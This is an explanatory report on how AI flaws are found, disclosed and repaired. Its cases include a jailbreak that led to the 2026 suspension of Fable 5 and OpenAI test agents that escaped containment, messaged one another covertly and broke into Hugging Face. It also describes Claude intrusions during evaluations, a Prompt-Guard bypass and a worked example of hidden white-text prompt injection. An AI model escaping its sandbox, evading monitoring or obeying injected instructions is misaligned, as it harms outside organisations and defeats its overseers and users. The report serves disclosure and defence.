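On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. It may not have acted entirely on its own initiative, since *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had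 asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning.

The government acted within a day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat they did not describe. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

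Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models worldwide. Nolan reports that the United States had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### Arguments over the order

CyberScoop reported that the government's main concern was that foreign adversaries could do what American researchers had done. Anthropic had given officials some reason to worry by repeatedly saying that models with Mythos's abilities were too dangerous for general release. If only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, a jailbreak within days of the launch looked serious. Semafor also reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it.

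The jailbreak may not fully explain the order. Herrera and Nolan describe an earlier quarrel over access to Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to the *Washington Post*.

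The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to repair the flaw. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had not refused to resolve the problem. At a minimum, Anthropic did not think the flaw justified taking the model down. In a statement that evening, it called the vulnerabilities in the demonstration minor and previously known.

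Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any jailbreak. It argued that recalling any model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no company can prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

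Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that two weeks of testing supported the company's technical claim. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models Anthropic tried could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but the security specialists who signed the protest letter in June had made much the same point.

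If the tests are right, this jailbreak gave adversaries nothing they could not get elsewhere. Officials could still reply that the safeguards had failed to do something Anthropic designed them to do, and that the next failure might expose more. There was no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak is, so each side could treat its own judgement as obviously right.

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security objected to any fix. Anthropic had asked for her opinion of Amazon's report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers' request was of the sort programmers make when defending their own software, and that trying to block it would make the model worse at finding and fixing bugs. Attackers could meanwhile use foreign and open-weight models, which American export controls do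 not cover.

Moussouris helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty. But an unnamed source told Axios that administration officials regarded the expert Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat". *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) identifies that expert as Moussouris.

The order also affects the incentives to report flaws. A company that reports a flaw to the government in confidence now has to consider that officials may shut the product down. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. But a developer that expects such an order has a strong reason to take a private report seriously before anyone else hears of it.

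### The new filter and its cost

Anthropic and the government agreed on a filter. Fable 5 already used classifiers, small AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the main model from answering dangerous requests. Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the new classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

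On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

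According to Anthropic, the new filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and the remaining answers lack the detail an attacker would need. It also says that government testers at CAISI examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The 99% figure covers only Amazon's technique and doesn't measure how the filter would perform against a method that nobody had tried when Anthropic trained it.

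Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some probably innocent requests as a safety margin, so that a user who gets slightly past the filter is still far from anything dangerous. A wider margin catches more attacks but annoys more customers. Fable's margin was already the widest Anthropic had used, and users had complained about it at the first launch.

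Because harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. As a made-up example, suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of harmful requests but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting that blocks 3% of harmless requests would stop about 30,000 of them and catch at most one more harmful request.

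In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that the filter now sent defenders to a weaker model in the middle of routine work, and that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic has not published the filter's false alarm rate before and after the change, so outsiders can't say how much work it disrupts. Her earlier statement that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" needs qualifying, because Anthropic did block the reported technique, although doing so caused the kind of disruption she had predicted.

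Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort each attack needs and how easily someone could learn the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first because it added little to existing tools. It would score higher on the last, since it was simple and journalists had described it within days. Both models were offline when those descriptions appeared, so readers could not use them against Fable 5 before the repair.

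A scale like this might have helped in June by making the disagreement between the government and Anthropic more specific. It would not have settled the argument, because officials would still have had to trust someone's measurement of the jailbreak's effect.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, ran their own code on 41 machines, and copied four private code repositories. The agents were OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skill with some of their safeguards switched off. They had escaped the isolated test environment and were looking for material that would help them with the test.

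Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It closed the holes in its software, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and digital keys. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by autonomous agents working from many short-lived environments. The company did not know who had run the agents or which model they used.

The dates do not support crediting this notice with exposing OpenAI. On July 17 OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two days later an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had used.

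On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke those credentials. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI then realised they were both investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* by the software developer Simon Willison. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI made the connection only through this contact. On July 21, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

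The companies therefore identified the agents through OpenAI's monitoring and a private exchange between them. The notice may have made the connection easier to spot on July 20, but OpenAI had known of the attack for at least three days without recognising it as its own test. Hugging Face could also have answered the question about credentials without publishing anything.

Willison (2026) writes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that OpenAI's public announcement inspired Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Ondrejka notes that two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusion.

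Those two organisations might never have learned of the break-ins if OpenAI had reported its incident only to Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged other AI companies to search their records too. Meta also acknowledged a break-in by its models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Of these cases, this one best shows a benefit that private reporting would have missed. OpenAI only had to announce what kind of failure had occurred, because other companies did not need a working exploit to know what to look for.

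### Warnings inside OpenAI

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents started leaving messages for one another on an internal server in May, well before the breach, and found a way to reach the internet. Around May 26 an internal team noticed some of this. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it.

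The agents' activity overloaded the server on July 4. Over the next two days OpenAI removed their access, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server's software and reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. By July 8 the agents had a new way to exchange messages, and they soon used another previously unknown vulnerability in the same software to get out.

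People at OpenAI had therefore seen parts of the problem for more than six weeks before the attack. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how important the messages between agents were. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." The argument that developers can't fix flaws they don't know about is incomplete, because some people at a developer can know about a flaw while others don't. In a company of thousands, a report also has to reach someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the work.

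The July 6 repair also fixed only part of the flaw. OpenAI and JFrog could fix vulnerabilities in the server software one at a time, but the models would still try to get past any barrier that kept them from the answers. OpenAI's later plan covers containment, monitoring, incident response and model training. As a result of the response, the company was still pausing some of its work on models at the end of August and had delayed the release of one called Astra.

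### Patching a model

The weakness behind a jailbreak comes from the way the model's weights respond to an unlimited variety of inputs. A programmer can replace a faulty line of code, but developers do not know how to reliably find and correct the weights responsible for a jailbreak.

Retraining comes closest of the available repairs to removing a flaw, but it is slow and can change behaviour that customers relied on. Showing that the retrained model resists known attacks also doesn't prove that the weakness is gone. A filter is much quicker to build, but it leaves the weakness in the model, where anyone who finds a request the filter doesn't block can still exploit it. OpenAI's first block on the extraction of training data failed in this way.

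Changes to the software around a model are the fixes most like traditional patches. If an assistant has no way to send data to an outside address, an attacker who fools it still can't receive the data by that route. A military agency may never be able to guarantee that a model will resist manipulation, but its engineers can decide which files the model reads, which messages it sends and which actions need a person's approval. OpenAI's experience shows that those barriers need testing too, because a capable model may find holes in them.

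A company that can repair a closed model for every user at once can also withdraw it from all of them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours. Users have no say in either decision. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, told reporters that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it was withdrawn. A military unit that depended on the same service would have lost it that evening, whether or not the flaw affected its work.

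Some of these protections do not transfer easily to a classified network. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which an intelligence agency would be unlikely to permit for secret material. An isolated copy would also need each filter update and the older model that takes over blocked requests.

### A flaw in open weights

In July 2024, Meta released Prompt-Guard-86M, a small open-weight model that developers could place in front of a larger language model to detect inputs that try to override the larger model's instructions. Within days, Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at the security company Robust Intelligence, found a trivial change to the input that let almost any attack go undetected. According to his company, the share of attacks that got through rose from less than 3% to nearly 100%. He described the problem on the project's public code page, where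 Meta and potential attackers could read about it at the same time.

In April 2025, nine months after the report, Meta released a successor, Llama Prompt Guard 2, with changes meant to resist this kind of manipulation. In the meantime, users had the weights and could test the flaw themselves, add their own check or stop relying on the model. Customers of a closed filter would have had fewer choices.

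Meta could not update the copies that people had already downloaded, and it had no complete list of companies to warn. A military contractor could likewise leave a flawed copy in use if it adapted an open model and then moved on to other work.

### Flaws that never reach the list

| Case | Finder | First told | Time to repair | Repair | Side effects | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
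| ChatGPT training data, 2023 | Nasr and colleagues | OpenAI, August 30 | About 3 months | Block on certain requests | None reported | Yes, a variation in January 2024 |
| Recovery of weights, 2024 | Carlini and colleagues | OpenAI, Google and others, before publication | Done by March 2024 | Less detail in the services' output | Some developers lost information | Unknown |
| Prompt-Guard-86M, 2024 | Priyanshu | Everyone, July 2024 | 9 months | New model | Users had to replace the old one | Persists in old copies |
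| EchoLeak, 2025 | Aim Security | Microsoft, January | About 4 months | Change on Microsoft's servers | None reported | A related leak in August 2025 |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Amazon | Anthropic, by about June 11 | Under 3 weeks | New filter | Worldwide suspension, then more false alarms | Unknown |
| OpenAI's escaping agents, 2026 | OpenAI staff, from May | Colleagues, then JFrog on July 6 | First repair by July 6, new containment from July 20 | Changes to software and containment | Delays to other models | Yes, within two days of the first repair |

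An average of these repair times would mean very little. Five of the six cases involve a large company with a reputation to protect and an outside finder who could attract attention. The sixth became public after the models damaged another company. The cases exclude flaws that developers repaired quietly, reports that companies ignored, and flaws that only an intelligence service knows about.

None of the six cases comes from a classified system. If a targeting model repeatedly misread one type of vehicle, the public would hear nothing, whether the operators noticed and the contractor retrained it or nobody noticed at all. OpenAI's record of what its agents did in May and June would probably have stayed private too if the agents hadn't broken into Hugging Face in July.

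## Surveys of how AI companies receive flaw reports

In most of the cases above, the finder could reach someone at the company who knew what to do with the report, but many AI companies have no way to receive flaw reports.

### A survey of 264 vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the companies from lists that the market research firm Gartner publishes for nine kinds of AI product. To find each policy, they searched the web, the main bug bounty platforms and a collection of security.txt files, which websites use to tell researchers where to send reports. They then checked each company's own site.

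The survey found no reporting channel, not even an email address, at 96 companies, or 36%. It may have missed a few channels, but a researcher with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too. About 40% of the companies paid bounties, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The other 21 gave only a contact address.

That left 168 policies. Piao and colleagues sorted each into standard parts, such as scope and legal protection, and searched it for AI terms. Only 48 vendors, 18% of the whole sample, mentioned AI flaws. They divided the relevant passages into 422 units and labelled each by topic. Two researchers separately labelled the same 100 units, and their agreement was 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so the labels probably don't depend much on who applied them.

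Companies that make large general-purpose models were more likely than the rest to have a channel for flaw reports. Only 8% of them had none, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. A military tool may combine a model from one company with software from another, so a good policy at the first company may not help someone who finds a flaw in the second company's software.

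The policies differed most over which AI flaws they covered. The table counts how often they accepted or excluded some of the main types.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user has no permission to take | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its outputs) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (planting bad training examples) | 6 | 1 |
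| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Although the numbers are small, there is a clear pattern. Vendors want reports of AI flaws that break a familiar security rule and of attacks that could let someone steal their intellectual property, but they are much less willing to take reports that a model said something false or dangerous.

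AI companies gave several reasons for excluding some flaws. Google wrote that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it, and that a complete fix may be infeasible. OpenAI wrote that model safety issues don't suit a bounty programme because nobody can fix them individually and directly. Meta excluded behaviour that researchers can't consistently reproduce.

These are fair reasons not to pay outsiders who report flaws, but they are less convincing as reasons not to want the information. If an intelligence tool produces a report of a meeting that never took place, the agency has a serious problem even if no attacker was involved. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, partly addressed this concern by offering a separate, unpaid channel for reports about model behaviour.

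A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. The study counted 115 vendors with such policies, and one of them, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. The 18% figure therefore understates how many companies would act on a report, though a researcher can't know in advance which ones would.

#### How far the policies lagged

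Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 260 academic papers and with 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay for prompt injection seems to have been much shorter. Piao and colleagues date the first policy to accept reports of it, from the software company Asana, to 2020. That date is doubtful, because the paper gives both March and June, and the term "prompt injection" came into use only in 2022.

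The seven-year delay concerns the wording of policies. Google or Microsoft might have accepted a report of model extraction in 2020 under their general rules, or found the problem themselves. Policies have also been catching up. Of the mentions of AI in policies, 70% date from 2023 and 2024, compared with about 45% of the incidents and papers.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on press coverage, which favours failures that anyone can see and understand. It would miss a quiet theft of data, so the true mismatch between the incidents and the flaws that vendors asked for may be smaller.

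### A common form and a centre to share it

In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre of MIT said that people who find AI flaws tend to keep quiet, email a single company, or post on social media before someone else can claim the discovery. A 2025 paper of the same name, by Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed a reporting system to replace these habits. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises the paper's main ideas.

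The first is a standard report in which the finder would identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name any policy it violates. For bad outputs, the finder would also measure how often they occur, because a model may fail on one attempt in fifty, and a developer who tried the input once would probably conclude that nothing was wrong.

The paper also recommends that developers run programmes that cover safety problems as well as security vulnerabilities, and that they offer a safe harbor. A company's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and either ban could be read broadly enough to cover an honest test. The safe harbor would be a promise not to take legal action unless the company had evidence that a researcher had broken the rules for testing.

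Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including data suppliers, model developers, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and consider requests to extend it, much as CERT/CC does for software. A shared centre makes sense because attacks often transfer between models, as they did in the red-teaming competitions. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than bugs at a single vendor.

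#### Twelve reporting systems and a new one

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned part of this plan into working software. They first reviewed 12 prominent reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts.

Many AI researchers didn't know that these flaw-reporting systems existed or which one to use. Each had its own scope and categories of harm, so someone who wanted to warn several organisations had to fill in several different forms. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest had 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.

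Some forms also omitted information that developers need. A customer can use Claude through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or another company's product, and a flaw may appear in only one of these. Developers told the team that they need to know the model's version and how the user reached it, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only two asked whether the finder had published the flaw or planned to. Few gave guidance on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

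FLARE-AI is an open-source form that begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the user to the proper authorities and stops. The other answers determine which questions follow. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The user can download the finished report without leaving a copy on the server, or send it to selected developers, security agencies and databases.

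The form still leaves room for judgement. The paper's sample report describes how researchers recovered weights from OpenAI's models, and its answer to whether harm has already occurred is yes. Another person might have answered no, because the researchers were only testing the attack.

Security researchers tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form on real flaws they had found, and the team changed it in response to their complaints. Nobody has yet measured whether developers repair flaws sooner when they receive a FLARE-AI report. Several organisations, including AI developers, have promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, but a company may still not act on a well-written report.

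### Objections to wider reporting

The most practical objection is the work of triage, which means deciding which reports are real and which are urgent. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that the company pays only the first person to report a flaw, and that it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. Changing a few words can produce a new input that exploits the same weakness. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that this could flood a shared system with near-identical reports, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning.

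Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute called bounties for getting past safeguards a potentially useful strategy. But according to Professional Security, they also warned that a company without sound processes might mishandle the reports it receives. A company should therefore hire people to read the reports before it invites the public to send them.

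Companies can reduce the load of reports by demanding stronger evidence. One OpenAI programme accepts certain attacks only if they work at least half the time. This removes many weak reports, but also some important ones. A flaw that makes a tool fail on one document in 200 would be far below the threshold, yet it would cause about 50 errors in 10,000 documents.

Another worry is that a safe harbor could protect people with bad intentions. Someone caught asking a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous could claim to be testing it. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page limits the protection to good-faith research, which must be done in a way that avoids harm and used mainly to improve safety. HackerOne also says a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to accepted practice, but HackerOne does not name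 an independent judge.

A company can more easily tell a tester from a criminal if the tester registers first. Anthropic gives accepted participants in its jailbreak programme a separate way to use the model and a fixed set of harmful questions, so it can recognise their work. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, however, the speaker objected that when only selected people have permission, everyone else still fears losing their accounts, and the company chooses who examines its product.

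A shared list of unrepaired flaws would also attract thieves, as critics said of Gold Eagle, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Their software keeps no central store to steal, but each recipient has a copy of the report and could leak it. A coordinator can limit the damage by sending the full method only to those who will work on the repair and a short warning to the rest.

### What the main laboratories changed

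*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. Partial protection was more common. In the 264-vendor survey, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had some kind of safe harbor clause, compared with 18% of those that did not.

In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise for AI research that companies can voluntarily adopt. It covers tests of unwanted outputs and of ways around safeguards, which older promises often did not clearly cover. CyberScoop compared it with a US Justice Department decision four years earlier to stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research. A company that adopts the promise commits only to not taking action itself, and adopting it does not add any product to the company's programme.

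The laboratories have expanded their bounty programmes. OpenAI's security programme rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between its launch in April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That month OpenAI (2026) opened a second public programme for safety problems that are not conventional vulnerabilities, such as text on a web page that makes a user's AI agent leak that user's data. The new programme excluded jailbreaks, for which OpenAI runs private programmes. In one of these, OpenAI raised the reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000.

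Anthropic also pays for jailbreaks. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a then-unreleased system. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) raised the maximum to $35,000 and made the programme permanent. People must apply to take part. Anthropic opened its separate security bounty to everyone in May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026).

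Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme sign an agreement not to disclose any jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. If the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model, the finder would apparently need Anthropic's permission to warn the competitor. A coordination centre is meant to solve this problem.

Google started a separate reward programme for AI after paying more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two Google managers admitting that "the scope of AI rewards wasn’t always clear".

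This is a considerable improvement on early 2025. But in August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. They also thought that companies could usually fix a jailbreak once they knew about it. If they are right, better reporting would lead companies to fix more jailbreaks, at least individual ones.

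### Government versions and classified networks

OpenAI's announcement of its safety programme refers to the company's products in general and does not name a government version. Anthropic's jailbreak programme gives testers a copy of its most advanced current model with the filters then in use. Neither document states whether a report about a version built for a government would qualify.

Public testing may still help government users indirectly. If the government version of a model has the same weights as the commercial one, a jailbreak that works on one will often work on the other. But an outsider can't find a flaw that comes from secret training data, a special filter or the way an agency has connected the model to its files.

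A developer's safe harbor waives only the developer's own legal claims, so anyone testing a government network also needs the agency's permission. HackerOne lists the UK Ministry of Defence as offering a safe harbor, and the US Department of Defense makes a similar promise for its publicly accessible systems. An outsider who broke into a classified network would have no such protection.

Reports from classified networks have to come from people with lawful access, such as the analysts who use a tool, the staff who maintain it or testers with clearances. These people cannot paste secret material into a company's web form. They would naturally tell the network's security staff, who can ask the office that bought the tool to contact the contractor. The contractor may then have to contact the company that made the model. At each step, someone has to decide what the next person may know, and a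 report can stop there if nobody has the authority or time to pass it on.

An agency could shorten this route by naming one office to receive reports of AI flaws and requiring its suppliers to provide contacts who have security clearances. It could also run a copy of FLARE-AI on the classified network, since the software is open source and can produce a report without sending it anywhere. Staff would then record the same details as people outside the agency, and the office could remove secret details before sharing the report.

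### A worked report

Suppose a contractor has built a tool called Docket, which uses a commercial closed model to summarise captured documents on a classified network. An analyst notices that a summary left out a paragraph about fuel deliveries. The original document contains a one-line instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading it to omit that paragraph.

The security staff write a harmless document about a bakery and hide a similar instruction in it. Docket omits the chosen paragraph in 14 of 20 runs. When the staff remove the hidden text, Docket includes the paragraph in all 20. The table shows how they might fill in a report and who could see each part.

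| Field | Entry | Model's developer | Other agencies using Docket | Public, after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Analyst's name and unit | Case number and a contact | Case number and a contact | No |
| System | Docket 2.3 with the March version of the model | Model version and settings | Yes | Model version |
| Place and date | Network, command and day | No | No | No |
| Description | Hidden text makes the tool omit passages from summaries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
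| Steps to reproduce | Bakery document and test settings | Yes | Security staff only | Reworded example |
| Frequency | 14 of 20 runs, and 0 of 20 without the hidden text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original evidence | Captured document and faulty summary | No | Only people cleared to see it | No |
| Harm so far | One faulty summary, which the analyst caught | No details | Yes | No |
| Deliberate use possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
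| Temporary protection | Remove invisible text and check summaries against originals | Yes | Yes, immediately | Yes |

The contractor would need nearly everything the other agencies see, plus the steps to reproduce the flaw. The other agencies need the warning and the temporary protection first, because they can act on both before anyone has designed a fix.

The bakery document makes most of this sharing possible because it lets the developer study the flaw without seeing any intelligence. The public example needs different wording because the enemy may have written the original instruction, and an exact copy would show them which document the agency had captured. Before releasing anything, the agency should also read the permitted fields together, since several harmless details may identify the network when combined.

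The security staff could next try the bakery document on the commercial version of the model. If the attack works there too, they can report it through the developer's ordinary channel without mentioning Docket. That protects the secret, but the developer may give the report low priority because it doesn't know an intelligence agency is affected. If the attack fails on the commercial version, the fault may lie in how Docket passes documents to the model, and the contractor should look there first.

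Twenty runs are enough to show that the hidden text has an effect, but not to measure it precisely. With 14 successes, the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 88%. A programme that accepts only attacks that work at least half the time might reasonably ask for more runs.

Whether a company accepts the report could also depend on the description. Of the 14 surveyed policies that addressed prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it. But before the analyst found the white text, people knew only that a summary had left something out, and many companies would have treated that as an ordinary model mistake. A company that rejects reports of ordinary mistakes may therefore also reject the first sign of an attack.
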